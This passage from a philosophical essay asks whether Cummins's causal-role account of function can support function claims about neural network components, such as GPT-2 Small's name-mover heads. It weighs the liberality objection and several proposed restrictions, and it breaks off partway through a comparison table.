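Haklay and colleagues also tested the experts' groupings without relying on anyone's descriptions. They swapped parts of two heads' weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If both heads do the same job, the predictions should change little. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with a higher score meaning that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The experts' groups in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit scored 0.21, while random groups averaged −0.28, so the experts' groups reflect a real but modest similarity between heads. In a circuit for a task about coloured objects, the experts' groups scored only 0.02.

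A whole head may also be too large a unit of analysis. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits each head into separate directions and finds that only a few of the directions in the name movers contribute meaningfully to IOI. Cummins's account can accommodate this finding, because it allows a part's capacity to be analysed in turn. But the finding would mean that "copying names" describes one of several things the head does.

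### Dividing the network or dividing the capacity

Interpretability researchers describe their procedure in terms close to Cummins's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many organisations, divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about the functional role of each part, and testing those hypotheses.

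The first step divides the network, whereas Cummins divides the capacity, and the obvious parts of a network may not match the sub-capacities. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks don't naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. They use "functional role" to mean what makes a component activate, what happens as a result, or preferably both. This is close to "function" in the plain sense of inputs and outputs. Such a description becomes a function claim in Cummins's sense only when someone uses it to explain a capacity of the whole network.

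The third step, validation, corresponds to Cummins's demand that the analysis be adequate. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They want researchers to test whether a hypothesis predicts how the network will behave, including when it will fail. The sentences with two Marys are a small test of that kind.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, start from the behaviour, as Cummins does. They take their terms from work on explanation in the life sciences. Decomposition means breaking a phenomenon into sub-functions, localisation means assigning a sub-function to a part, and recomposition means rebuilding the system using what researchers have learned. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) also recommends these three strategies for deep networks.

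Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how its early layers detect lines, combine them into simple curves, and then combine both into full curves. One of them then set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a mistaken account of the circuit would probably have failed it. The test is also more demanding than keeping 26 trained heads and checking that they still work.

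Kästner and Crook argue more broadly that AI researchers should look for a network's functional organisation, as biologists do with organisms. Most methods for explaining AI systems are used for narrower questions, such as which part of an image influenced a particular decision. One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks the written label "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers could explain the mistake once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook think such knowledge helps people predict failures in new situations, so they consider it important for safety.

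Some critics think that models with billions of parameters are too complex for this kind of analysis. In the preprint of their paper, Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur within a network and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. They add that AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because AI researchers know every connection weight and can carry out any intervention exactly.

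Kästner and Crook want to explain how a system works as a whole, but the IOI circuit explains only how one model completes one kind of sentence. An account of the whole network would need many such analyses, an explanation of how they fit together, and a way to choose which capacities to include. Kästner and Crook partly leave that choice to the investigator, since they count a pattern in a network as relevant only if it bears on someone's "epistemic goals", meaning what that person wants to know. But they also describe circuits as functional units that neurons organise themselves into during training. These claims are compatible if training produces the patterns and people's goals determine which of them are worth describing.

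## Why is Cummins's account said to make every effect a function?

If investigators may choose any capacity of a system to explain, almost anything a part does will contribute to some capacity they could choose. Critics conclude that Cummins's account counts too many effects as functions, a charge known as the liberality objection. The blog post *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives a blunt version of the view they attack, on which anything a part contributes causally to a complex system counts as a function. Generating pressure waves would then be one of the functions of a beating heart.

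Cummins had used the same objection against Hempel and Nagel. He argued that any effect of a part contributes to some activity or condition of the containing system, so they needed a principled way to decide which activities count. In a footnote he called it surprising that Nagel's general formula doesn't address the problem. But Cummins's own definition doesn't specify which activities count either. It requires an appropriate and adequate analysis of whatever capacity the investigator has chosen, and critics doubt that this is enough. Their examples support several complaints, some more damaging than others.

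### Side effects

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the heart-sounds objection to Millikan's paper *An Ambiguity in the Notion of Function* (1989). A heart pumps blood and also makes a thump that doctors can listen to. One could explain either effect in the way Cummins describes, yet biologists call only the first a function.

Usefulness doesn't separate the two effects cleanly. The philosophers Frankfurt and Poole pointed out in 1966 that heart sounds do contribute to health and survival, because doctors use them in diagnosis. Cummins mentions this as a problem for Hempel, but it also suggests an analysis in which the containing system is a doctor, a stethoscope and a patient, and the target capacity is detecting a leaking valve. Detecting a leak is quite different from making a noise, and few people would object to saying that the sounds function as a sign of valve disease.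 Heart sounds are a problem for Cummins only if the analysis is as poor as the one in his "circulatory noise" example, and he had already denied that such an analysis supports a function claim.

Morrow (2022), in *A Causal-Role Account of Ecological Role Functions*, thinks Cummins's account can deal with side effects as it stands. Beavers make gnawing sounds while they fell trees. Felling trees helps to explain what the ecosystem can do, but she says the sounds contribute to no relevant explanation. Her answer depends heavily on which explanations count as relevant. Someone studying how other animals avoid beavers might well cite the noise, though it would still play no part in explaining how a pond forms behind a dam.

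### Harmful effects

Critics find better examples in disease. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that the human body has capacities to die of various diseases, and that anyone can analyse these capacities as Cummins recommends. Liver flukes are parasites that live in the liver, so the liver has the function of accommodating them, relative to the body's capacity to die of an infestation. Philip Kitcher made a similar objection using oncogenes, which can cause cancer.

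The three measures of explanatory interest that count against the circulatory noise do not rule out these cases. An explanation of how an infestation kills somebody is a good analysis by those measures, because it has many steps and each organ's contribution is simpler than the death and different in type from it.

Morrow finds the same problem in ecology. Sea otters eat urchins, which eat kelp. When otters declined along parts of the west coast of North America, urchins multiplied and destroyed the kelp forests. Ecologists count eating urchins as a function of otters, but not eliminating them. After algae bloom in a lake, decomposers can use up the oxygen and kill the fish. Decomposition is a function of these organisms, but oxygen depletion is not, even though it helps explain why the fish died. Morrow admits that it sounds odd to speak of a lake's capacity to kill its fish, but she sees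 nothing illegitimate in it. Cummins's definition therefore seems to give the decomposers a function that ecologists don't recognise.

Heart sounds can look irrelevant to anything a physiologist wants to explain, but oxygen depletion is central to explaining why the fish died, so Cummins cannot dismiss it as a side effect. Ecologists also don't withhold the word "function" simply because the result is bad. Eucalyptus trees produce compounds that stimulate fire, and Morrow says that promoting fire is one of their functions even though severe fires can keep a forest from regenerating. Sometimes the description of the effect seems to matter more than the effect. Ecologists call browsing a function but not overbrowsing, even though deer that overbrowse a forest are doing what deer always do, in a place with too many of them. Morrow adds a condition to Cummins's account to explain this distinction.

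A defender of Cummins can also accept the harmful functions. An explanation of how flukes kill people has to include what the liver contributes. Griffiths calls the resulting functions "very strange", but he uses them to show that the functions that explain why an organ exists are only some of those that Cummins's method yields, not to refute the account.

### Things that have no purpose

Griffiths also describes a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe, where it happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt helps explain how the pipe controls the flow, so it has a function on Cummins's account. But unlike the one-way valves in human veins, the dirt isn't there because of what it does. Critics complain that Cummins gives the heart spurious functions in addition to its real one, but they think the dirt should have no function at all.

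Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives the example of clouds, which make the rain that fills rivers and keeps soil moist enough for plants. On Cummins's definition, this is arguably their function in the water cycle, yet clouds have no purpose. Millikan still calls his notion of function "a highly illuminating one". She thinks it explains what it is for a thing to *function as* something, as a rock can function as a paperweight, but she reserves *the function of* a thing for its purpose.

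Cummins defines both phrases with a single formula, so he can't use Millikan's distinction without changing his wording. But he had set aside the purposes of designers and users, and Millikan grants that he wasn't trying to analyse purpose. If he wasn't, the clouds example shows that people use the word "function" in two ways, but it doesn't refute his account of one of them.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dirt's capacity to obstruct the flow is neither simpler than the pipe's capacity to control it nor really different from it, so the analysis has no interest by Cummins's own measures. The water cycle is a stronger example, since evaporation, rain and rivers have to work together to keep the soil moist. It is hard to reconcile with another of Millikan's claims, that nothing in the actual world has "interesting Cummins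 functions" without also having a corresponding purpose. Clouds have no purpose, so they fit that claim only if their role in the cycle is uninteresting.

Cheng (2016), in *A Plea for the Plurality of Function*, collects many of these counterexamples, including Kitcher's rocks that widen a river delta, and argues that they merely sound wrong. He proposes replacing "the function" with "one salient effect" whenever someone uses the word in Cummins's sense. Calling rain a salient effect of clouds sounds fine, but the paraphrase leaves out the effect's role in explaining a capacity. An effect can be salient without helping to explain any capacity, and the effect of entropy neurons in a language model is easy to overlook even though it helps explain how the model avoids overconfidence.

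### Does interest alone pick out functions?

Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, object to the role that investigators play in Cummins's account. They cite his paper as an example of eliminativism, their name for the view that nature contains no functions and people use the word for whichever effects interest them. On this view, they say, kidneys have one function for the anatomist and another for the chef.

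Bigelow and Pargetter reply that kidneys would have had their function even if no people had existed to take an interest in it. They add that some effects interest people without being functions, and that some functions interest nobody. Physicists, for instance, may like rainbows, but they would deny that the function of mists is to make them. Bigelow and Pargetter consider this argument against eliminativism weighty but not conclusive.

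This objection has less force against Cummins, because he never said that interest in an effect is enough to make it a function. A chef would have to analyse something, such as how a pie gets its flavour, to ascribe a function to a kidney, and that analysis would not change the kidney's function in the animal. Rainbows mostly follow from the laws of optics applied to water droplets, so they suit Cummins's subsumption strategy better than an analysis into functions.

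Cummins defines a part's function relative to an analysis, but his definition doesn't say that anyone must have thought of the analysis. On this reading, kidneys had a function before there were people, because it was already true that they remove waste and that this helps to explain how the blood stays clean. If somebody did have to work out the analysis, kidneys would have had no function until physiologists worked it out.

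Even so, people choose which capacity to explain, and Weber reports that many critics object in particular to this dependence on the aims of an investigation. Whether it makes function claims arbitrary is a separate question, but it certainly makes some of them easy to justify, as neural networks illustrate.

### The objection for a neural network

The argument needs only a component, a patch and a free choice of prompts and metric. Let $z_v(x)$ be the logit that a model gives to token $v$ on input $x$. Let $z'_v(x)$ be the logit it gives after a researcher replaces one component's activation with the one it takes on some other input. The patch therefore makes a difference of

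$$\delta_v(x)=z_v(x)-z'_v(x).$$

Call a component inert if no such patch changes any logit on any input. A neuron whose activation never varies is inert in this sense, because the patch puts back the value that was already there. For any other kind of component, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the component is not inert, there is at least one input $x^*$, one patch and one token $v$ for which $\delta_v(x^*)\neq 0$.
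2. The researcher takes $x^*$ as the whole set of inputs and the logit of $v$ as the metric.
3. The component's effect on that metric is $\delta_v(x^*)$, which is not zero.

Every component that is not inert has a non-zero effect on some metric for some set of inputs, such as one logit on one input. Producing that logit on that input is something the model can do, and Cummins does not rank capacities by importance, so every such component is relevant to some capacity of the model.

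The argument works almost as well with the logit difference, so it doesn't depend on the peculiar metric. For two tokens $u$ and $v$, the patch changes the logit difference by $\delta_u(x)-\delta_v(x)$. If this is zero for every pair of tokens, the patch has shifted all the logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if a component affects the model's predictions at all, patching it changes the logit difference for some pair of tokens. Swapping the two tokens reverses the sign, so a component that helps the model predict $u$ over $v$ also hinders it from predicting $v$ over $u$.

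Using more prompts doesn't block the argument either. Effects in opposite directions may cancel in an average, but the researcher can select only the prompts on which the patch moves the logit difference the same way. Requiring the effect to be a large share of the total doesn't help much, because near ties between tokens are easy to find in a large vocabulary. If the model gives two tokens logits of 7.310 and 7.300, and a patch halves the gap to 0.005, the patched component accounts for half of the model's preference for the first token, even though that preference was negligible.

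In practice, researchers usually start with a behaviour that already interests them, such as picking the right name. But Cummins's definition doesn't require them to, which is why critics call it too liberal.

### Why an effect is not yet a function

The argument establishes that a component has an effect on a number. Cummins also requires an analysis that cites something the component can do and adequately accounts for the target capacity. The obvious analysis here is no better than that of the circulatory noise. On that analysis, the component raises the logit of $u$ relative to $v$, and this explains why the model gives $u$ the higher logit.

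A component can even have a large effect on a capacity that interests researchers without having a place in their analysis of it. For example, GPT-2 Small cannot pick the right name without its MLPs, yet the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe includes no step that the MLPs perform. The size of their effect doesn't show whether the MLPs have a function in the task that nobody has described or supply general conditions that the heads need. Even in the second case, a fuller analysis might mention them.

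Conversely, removing an attention head that has a backup may change nothing, even if the head is part of a correct analysis. So a non-zero effect on the chosen metric is neither enough nor always necessary for having a function.

Closer agreement with the network doesn't guarantee an adequate analysis either. Some researchers look for a causal abstraction, a simpler model in which changing a variable has the same consequences as changing the corresponding parts of the network. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a simple model that meets a formal definition of causal abstraction and gives the right output on every input considered, but makes wrong predictions on a wider range of inputs. The post concludes that the definition does not capture the computation the network performs.

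A critic can give a stronger example than a single logit. The network's arithmetic is an analysis of its capacity to predict text, because the operations of its heads and neurons, in the right order, yield its predictions exactly. The analysis does well on all three of Cummins's measures, since the parts are far simpler than the capacity and very different from it, and their organisation is very complex. Relative to this analysis, every component that affects the predictions arguably has a function. People couldn't follow the whole analysis, but Cummins's definition doesn't require that they can. The critic is therefore probably right that, on Cummins's account, nearly every component of a network has *some* function.

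It is much harder to show that a component has a particular function than that it has some function. Every component may contribute to some capacity without contributing to the one a researcher has named, let alone in the way the researcher describes. Once Conmy and colleagues had fixed a task, a metric and a threshold, their algorithm discarded nearly all of GPT-2 Small's connections. The function of Quirke's clock-time head is probably not to carry the instruction to add, though the head surely has a function relative to some other analysis.

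## Which restrictions have been proposed, and what does each exclude?

Philosophers have tried to make Cummins's account less liberal by restricting either the kind of analysis that can support a function claim or the capacities that such an analysis can be used to explain. Nearly all of them were thinking of organisms, so to apply their proposals to a neural network, we have to ask what could stand in for survival, a species or an evolutionary past.

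Three cases help distinguish the proposals. The first is the thump of the heart, a side effect that doctors can use. The second is Griffiths's bit of dirt, which happens to act as a one-way valve in a pipe. The third is an imaginary neuron in a language model whose activation is nearly the same on every input, so it adds almost the same vector to the residual stream each time. If a researcher sets the activation to zero, the model gets many answers wrong. Critics of Cummins are fairly sure that the thump and the dirt have no function. The neuron is harder to judge because it carries no information about the question, yet the model relies on it, much as a radio relies on the steady voltage from its battery even though that voltage carries no information about the broadcast.

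### Simpler parts and more levels

Cummins's own account already included a restriction. It measures an analysis's explanatory interest by how simple the parts' capacities are compared with the capacity being explained, how much they differ from it in type, and how complex their organisation is. The thump does badly on these measures in an analysis of circulatory noise, but well in an analysis of how doctors detect leaking valves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dirt as excluded, because obstructing a flow is too similar to controlling it. But the dirt is no longer excluded in a slightly larger system, where the pipe leads from a hand pump to a tank on a roof. The tank fills because each stroke pushes water up the pipe and the dirt stops it from running back down. Blocking the backflow is simpler than storing water on a roof, and it has to happen between strokes.

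The neuron's status also depends on the analysis. It would be trivial to explain the model's right answers by the neuron's capacity to make the answers right. A better analysis would follow the vector to the parts that read it. Suppose a later neuron has, in simplified form, the activation

$$\max(0,\ \mathbf a\cdot\mathbf x-b),$$

where $\mathbf x$ is the residual stream, $\mathbf a$ is the direction that the later neuron reads and $b$ is its threshold. If $b$ is 4 and the near-constant neuron always contributes 3 to $\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf x$, the other parts need to contribute only a little more than 1 to activate the later neuron. Without the constant they would need more than 4, and the later neuron might stay silent on questions where the model needs it. Adding a fixed vector is much simpler than answering questions and quite unlike it, so this explanation does well on Cummins's measures.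 The training objective, the designer's purpose and the way people use the model have no bearing on the result.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, complains that Cummins doesn't explain what makes one capacity less sophisticated than another, or different in type. Parts may be less sophisticated than the whole just because they are parts. Craver thinks the measures track signs of a good explanation without identifying what makes it good. Cummins could reply that he never promised a sharp line. But the tank on the roof suggests that sharper measures wouldn't help much, since one can often improve a poor score by choosing a larger system.

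Paul Davies proposed a stricter condition in *Norms of Nature* (2001). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his condition is that a part has functions only if it belongs to a hierarchically organised system, one that does what it does because of its organisation at a lower level. Only effects due to this organisation count. This excludes the vibration that the heartbeat causes in the breastbone, for example, because it contributes nothing to any larger capacity of the circulatory system or the organism. The heart's thumping sound presumably fails for the same reason, unless the doctor listening to it is counted as part of the system. A pipe with some dirt in it has little or no hierarchy, although the plumbing of a whole building might have one.

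The layers of a network are stages in a sequence, not levels in Davies's sense, since later layers aren't made of earlier ones. A more plausible hierarchy has neurons and attention heads at the bottom, circuits above them and the whole model at the top. The near-constant neuron would meet Davies's restriction if the later neurons that depend on it belong to a circuit, but someone would first have to identify that circuit.

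Cummins accepts that a heart that can't pump lacks the function of pumping. Davies goes further and holds that natural traits "cannot malfunction". He argues that we expect a deformed heart to pump only because we have seen similar-looking hearts that do. He thinks the idea that a part can fail to do what it should fits badly with what exists according to the natural sciences. Neander objects that biologists still classify diseased organs by their functions. Requiring hierarchy doesn't exclude harmful functions either, because a tumour that grows its own blood supply has several levels of organisation.

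### Parts of a mechanism

Craver's own remedy requires the containing system to be a mechanism, which he defines as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from some starting conditions to some end. He explains organisation by contrast with a mere sum, using conditions from the philosopher William Wimsatt. In a mere sum, one can swap or regroup the parts without changing the property in question. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of that property, and the parts neither help nor hinder one another. The volume of a glass of gin meets these conditions, but circulation doesn't, because a kidney can't take the place of a heart.

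A near-constant neuron can affect the model's answers in both ways. One route leads straight to the logits. If the neuron adds $c\,\mathbf w$ to the stream, and $\mathbf u_v$ is the direction that the unembedding reads for token $v$, the logit of $v$ rises by

$$c\,\mathbf u_v\cdot\mathbf w$$

on every input, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. One could split this contribution between two neurons in the same layer and the total would be the same, so on this route the neuron is like a measure of gin. The other route leads through later neurons with thresholds. There, the effect depends on which neurons read the vector and on what the other parts contribute. On Craver's account, the neuron has a mechanistic role because of the second route, but arguably not because of the first.

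The requirement also helps test function claims. Craver points out that a part cannot fill a proposed role if it is in the wrong place or acts at the wrong time. This is easy to check in a network. In a single pass, a neuron in layer 8 cannot help a neuron in layer 5 reach its threshold, and it can affect other positions in the text only through attention heads in later layers.

Craver's distinction between isolated and contextual descriptions helps explain how a part that does the same thing every time can still have a role. Saying that the heart contracts describes it in isolation. Saying that it expels blood adds some context, and saying that it distributes oxygen adds much more. Described in isolation, the neuron produces about the same number every time, but in context it keeps later neurons close enough to their thresholds for other parts to activate them.

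Craver's restrictions do not exclude the heart's thump. He says that the idea that a heart is for "glub-blub noises" seems absurd only until someone thinks of a suitable mechanism, such as medical diagnosis or the development of hearing in a fetus. The dirt that works as a valve presumably qualifies too, since it does so only in the right position. Craver is also willing to speak of roles in the mechanisms of heart disease and high blood pressure. He restricts how a part has to contribute but not what it may contribute to, because the activity at the top of the hierarchy is whatever somebody wants to understand.

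*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on a perspective, so do the levels of a mechanism, and so Craver can't be a realist about levels while treating functions as perspectival. If that is right, the division of a network into neurons, circuits and a whole model also depends on what researchers want to explain. Craver replies to the general worry about perspective by arguing that functions are no worse off than ordinary causal explanations, which also rest on background assumptions about what matters.

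Craver has a better answer than Davies on broken parts, at least for animals. A broken kidney is still recognisable by its position, its shape and the vessels attached to it, so physiologists can work out what kidneys generally do and ascribe that function to the broken one. Attention heads have no such marks, and if OpenAI had trained GPT-2 Small again from different random weights, head 9 in layer 9 might have done something else. Researchers recognise a name mover mainly by its copying, so one that had stopped copying would be hard to identify.

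### Survival and other goals

Restricting the target capacity deals more directly with the liver that accommodates flukes. Christopher Boorse proposed in the 1970s that functions are contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction, and dying of an infestation isn't one of those goals. Bigelow and Pargetter defend a related theory, on which a trait has a function if it gives a creature a "survival-enhancing propensity" in its natural habitat. They read Boorse as requiring the trait to help a high enough proportion of such creatures survive, whereas they treat frequencies only as evidence of the propensity. They point out that the function of a bee's sting is fairly clear, although most bees never use it.

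Doctors use the heart's thump to diagnose illness, so Bigelow and Pargetter's theory implies that it has the function of alerting doctors, which they admit "sounds wrong". They reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping. It would occur whether or not doctors listened, so its usefulness doesn't help it persist. They suggest that a careful version of the theory might exclude automatic contributions of this kind, but they don't work one out.

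The dirt does not help a creature survive. But for artefacts, Bigelow and Pargetter are attracted to a wider theory, on which a structure has a function if its effects make it likely that someone will select it. On that theory, a plumber who noticed that the dirt was useful and left it there would seem to give it a function.

A language model's natural habitat would be its deployment distribution, meaning the range of inputs it gets in use. Survival has no exact counterpart, but low loss on those inputs is a simple substitute. Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on input $x$, and let $L_{-c}(x)$ be its loss after researchers remove component $c$ in some agreed way. The component helps on a distribution $D$ if

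$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[L_{-c}(x)-L(x)\big]>0.$$

Fixing $D$ settles some conflicts between function claims. The attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small reduces loss on ordinary web text but makes the model worse at completing names in sentences about John and Mary. If people use the model mostly to continue ordinary text, the head's function is to suppress copying, and the harm to name completion is a side effect. The near-constant neuron passes the same test if the model needs it for the questions people usually ask. The by-product exception doesn't obviously apply to this neuron, because training could have changed or removed its contribution.

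Bigelow and Pargetter say that when a creature's surroundings change suddenly, we keep calling the old surroundings its natural habitat for a while, then switch to the new ones at some vague point. It is similarly unclear when the natural habitat changes for a model that learned from web pages but is now used to answer customers. They also apply the idea inside the body, where an organ's habitat is a healthy set of other organs. By that standard, the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small would, surprisingly, have little or no function, because they do little in an undamaged network.

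Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, are more specific about which goals count, listing survival, development, reproduction and helping others. They count only the regular contributions that a type of trait makes to these goals as functions. Nerve cells give off heat, but Dong and Piccinini treat the heat as incidental and signalling as the function. They also exclude lucky accidents. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office, that doesn't give headaches the function of saving people from bombs. The dirt is neither part of an organism nor a tool that anyone made, so it presumably has no function either.

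Language models don't grow up or reproduce, so on this account their parts would have functions only through people's goals. The near-constant neuron would have a function when correct answers help somebody. Its function would then depend on whose goals count, since the same answers might help a student or someone committing fraud.

The organisational account of Matteo Mossio and colleagues is stricter and places the goal within the system itself. Dong and Piccinini consider it mostly compatible with their own account. On this account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart has a function because it circulates the blood that keeps it alive. The account excludes the thump, which doesn't help keep the heart alive, and the dirt, which the pipe does nothing to maintain. But a language model doesn't maintain its own weights, so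 nothing in it would have a function, including heads whose contribution to a task researchers understand well.

### What parts typically do

Another way to exclude lucky accidents is to ask what parts of a given type typically do. Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, defines a function relative to a goal and a circumstance. Items of a type have the function of $\phi$-ing in a system only if, in that circumstance, they typically contribute to one of the system's goals by $\phi$-ing. Polar bears' fur, for example, helps keep them alive in the Arctic by reducing heat loss, but it wouldn't do so in the tropics. Rubner defines a goal as a capacity exercised at a particular level of organisation, such as an organism's capacity to maintain itself or the circulatory system's capacity to transport nutrients.

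Rubner treats the heart's usefulness in diagnosis as accidental, unlike its pumping. Rubner's account excludes the dirt because bits of dirt don't typically act as valves. Inventing a type, "dirt that acts as a valve", wouldn't change this, because Rubner identifies types by their structure rather than by what they do.

Boorse also relied on what is statistically normal, and so do Justin Garson, Corey Maley and Piccinini. Rubner argues that Garson, Maley and Piccinini's version fails to separate functions from accidents. This seems hard to do because, in a country where doctors routinely listen to hearts, the thump regularly helps to save lives, so regularity alone doesn't exclude it. Dong and Piccinini can call the heat of nerve cells incidental because it serves none of their four goals, but they would need a different reason to dismiss the thump.

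Typicality doesn't determine which goal to use either. Boorse observed that most behaviour contributes to the survival of the individual, the species and its genes at the same time, and that different fields of biology may therefore start from different goals. Rubner accepts this and concludes that one part can have several functions.

For organisms, the standard of comparison is usually other members of the species. Separately trained networks are less helpful, because a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the others. It makes more sense to compare the same neuron's behaviour across all the tokens the model processes. The near-constant neuron's behaviour is then highly typical, and the neuron has a function if it usually contributes to the answers. However, this comparison loses the ordinary idea of malfunction. Copies of a model share the same weights, so none has a deformed neuron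 unless somebody has damaged or altered that copy.

### What parts did in the past

Restrictions based on history can admit a part that isn't useful now. In *Neo-functional Analysis* (2007), the philosopher Predrag Šustar adds "phylogenetical restrictions", which concern evolutionary descent, to Cummins's method. He draws them from work in molecular biology and argues that they bring the rival theories of function closer together. Such restrictions exclude the dirt, since dirt has no ancestors. But descent alone can't exclude the heart's thump, because animals inherit hearts that both thump and pump. For a neuron, the nearest equivalent of descent would be its job in the base model that developers trained further to make the present one.

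McClamrock proposes a restriction that does separate pumping from thumping. F is the function of a structure only if its performing F is part of the causal explanation for its ability to perform F. Hearts can pump as well as they do partly because earlier hearts pumped. They also gradually clog the coronary arteries until a heart attack kills the animal, which McClamrock describes as acting as a "slow-burning fuse on lifespan", but animals don't have hearts because of this effect. A structure can acquire functions over time. Wings probably first spread because they regulated temperature, and selection for flight later shaped their size and muscles, so McClamrock counts both as functions. He would presumably exclude the dirt unless somebody kept it because it worked.

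In an aside, McClamrock notes that learning or training might let a structure's function shape the structure within a single individual. That is close to what happens when a network learns. Suppose the near-constant neuron has activation $n_t$ at position $t$, average activation $\bar n$ and output vector $\mathbf w$. Let $\mathbf g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at that point, which is the direction that would increase the loss fastest. One step of simple gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, changes the output vector by

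$$\Delta\mathbf w=-\eta\sum_t n_t\,\mathbf g_t\approx-\eta\,\bar n\sum_t\mathbf g_t.$$

The approximation holds because the activation hardly varies. Training therefore moves the neuron's contribution, $\bar n\,\mathbf w$, in the direction that lowers the loss over all positions together, as it would move a trainable constant that the designer had added to the stream. The neuron writes that vector partly because of the vector's effect on the loss, and this seems to be roughly what McClamrock requires.

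The resemblance to natural selection is loose. Animals with better hearts left more descendants than animals with worse ones, but gradient descent never compares a network that has the neuron with one that lacks it. It responds only to what a small change would do. A penalty on large weights narrows the gap. If the penalty adds $\lambda\mathbf w$ to the gradient, the output vector stops changing only when

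$$\lambda\,\mathbf w=-\sum_t n_t\,\mathbf g_t.$$

If increasing the vector's length stopped lowering the loss, nothing would balance the penalty and the vector would shrink. A vector that remains large after a long period of such training is therefore probably still useful. Stolfo and colleagues reasoned this way about entropy neurons.

Historical restrictions give strange results for things without a history. Bigelow and Pargetter imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Its hearts would pump blood, but on a historical theory that wouldn't be their function. Dong and Piccinini give a more realistic example, a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest an unfamiliar sugar. The mutation helps straight away but would have no function until selection had favoured it. A defender can answer that a new trait may be useful before it has a function,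 which sounds odd in ordinary speech but isn't obviously false.

McClamrock's treatment of artefacts covers some of the equivalent cases in networks. He says that a screw on a car's carburettor has the function of adjusting the idle speed because the designers put it there to do that. Similarly, if someone sets a neuron's weights by hand, as one of Chris Olah's colleagues did for an artificial curve detector, the designer's purpose can replace the training history. Neither the designer's purpose nor the training history accounts for a copying error that happens to improve a model.

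### Functions with and without a standard

Some of these disagreements become less sharp if "function" covers two kinds of claim. Neander distinguishes minimal functions, roughly what parts do or can do in a system, from normal-proper functions, what parts are supposed to do. Rubner adopts Neander's two tests for normal-proper functions. A part must be able to have the function even if it can't perform it, and its functions must differ from the benefits it brings by luck. The heart's thump and the dirt's effect can count as minimal functions even if neither the heart nor the dirt is supposed to produce them.

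Neander and Rubner both think that explanations of how bodies work use the more demanding notion of function, which sets a standard that a part can fail to meet. Neander bases this standard on history, while Rubner bases it on what is typical now. Much circuit research seems to need only minimal functions. For instance, the claim that L9H9 is a name mover sets no standard that the attention head could fail to meet.

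To claim that a component has malfunctioned, a researcher needs a standard of correct performance for that component as well as for the whole model. GPT-2 Small makes more mistakes when the prompt repeats "Mary" as well as "John", but this doesn't show that any head has malfunctioned. The heads may be doing what they usually do, on a sentence for which that procedure gives the wrong answer. Neander's distinction doesn't reduce the number of minimal functions, so it doesn't answer the liberality objection for anyone who thinks that even minimal functions should be scarce.

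### Stating the goal

Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, makes the choice of capacity part of the function claim. He analyses function as a relation among four things, a part $X$, a goal state $G$, a system $S$ and an activity $\phi$:

$$F(X,G,S,\phi).$$

This is true if and only if $S$'s having $G$ depends on $X$'s $\phi$-ing. A "goal state" needn't be anyone's goal, and it can be an activity such as the circulation of blood. If $G$ is circulation, Weber gets Cummins's account. If $G$ is present fitness or survival, the result is close to Bigelow and Pargetter's account. If $G$ is the past fitness that caused selection, the function is a selected effect.

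According to Weber, a function claim has no truth value unless it specifies a goal state. His restriction therefore excludes a way of talking about parts rather than any kind of part. For example, the claim that training makes each attention head "perform a function" is incomplete unless it specifies what the function contributes to.

All three test cases can pass once someone supplies a goal, at least if we extend Weber's account beyond biology. The thump has a function relative to diagnosis, the dirt relative to the control of flow, and the neuron relative to the model's answers. Weber accepts that his account allows a vast number of functions, but replies that few are scientifically interesting. He suggests that a very short-lived or fragile property would hardly be a goal state, though he doesn't insist on it. If he did, he could exclude a model's slight preference between two tokens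 with nearly equal logits on a single prompt, since almost any change to the prompt might reverse it.

Weber's use of dependence causes a problem when a system has a backup. A patient on a dialysis machine no longer depends on the kidneys to regulate the body's salt and water, yet the kidneys still seem to have that function. Weber acknowledges the problem and leaves it for later, but it is hard to postpone for neural networks. If "depends" is taken literally, GPT-2 Small's choice of the right name barely depends on its name mover heads, because backup heads can replace them.

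In a 2026 restatement of causal-role theory, Weber again describes Cummins's functions as relative to the goal of an investigation, but he proposes to understand this relativity differently so that functions can still be objective features of organisms. Whether functions are objective is a separate question from how many there are.

### What could set the goal for a network?

The restrictions give quite different results, and they call on different facts about a network:

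| Restriction | Heart sounds | Dirt in the pipe | Near-constant neuron | What matters in a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest of the analysis | Function in diagnosis | Function in a larger system | Function if the analysis explains its effect | Nothing outside the analysis |
| Hierarchical organisation | None | None in a simple pipe | Function if it serves a circuit | Nothing outside the network |
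| Place in a mechanism | Function in diagnosis | Function | Function if later parts interact with it | Nothing outside the network |
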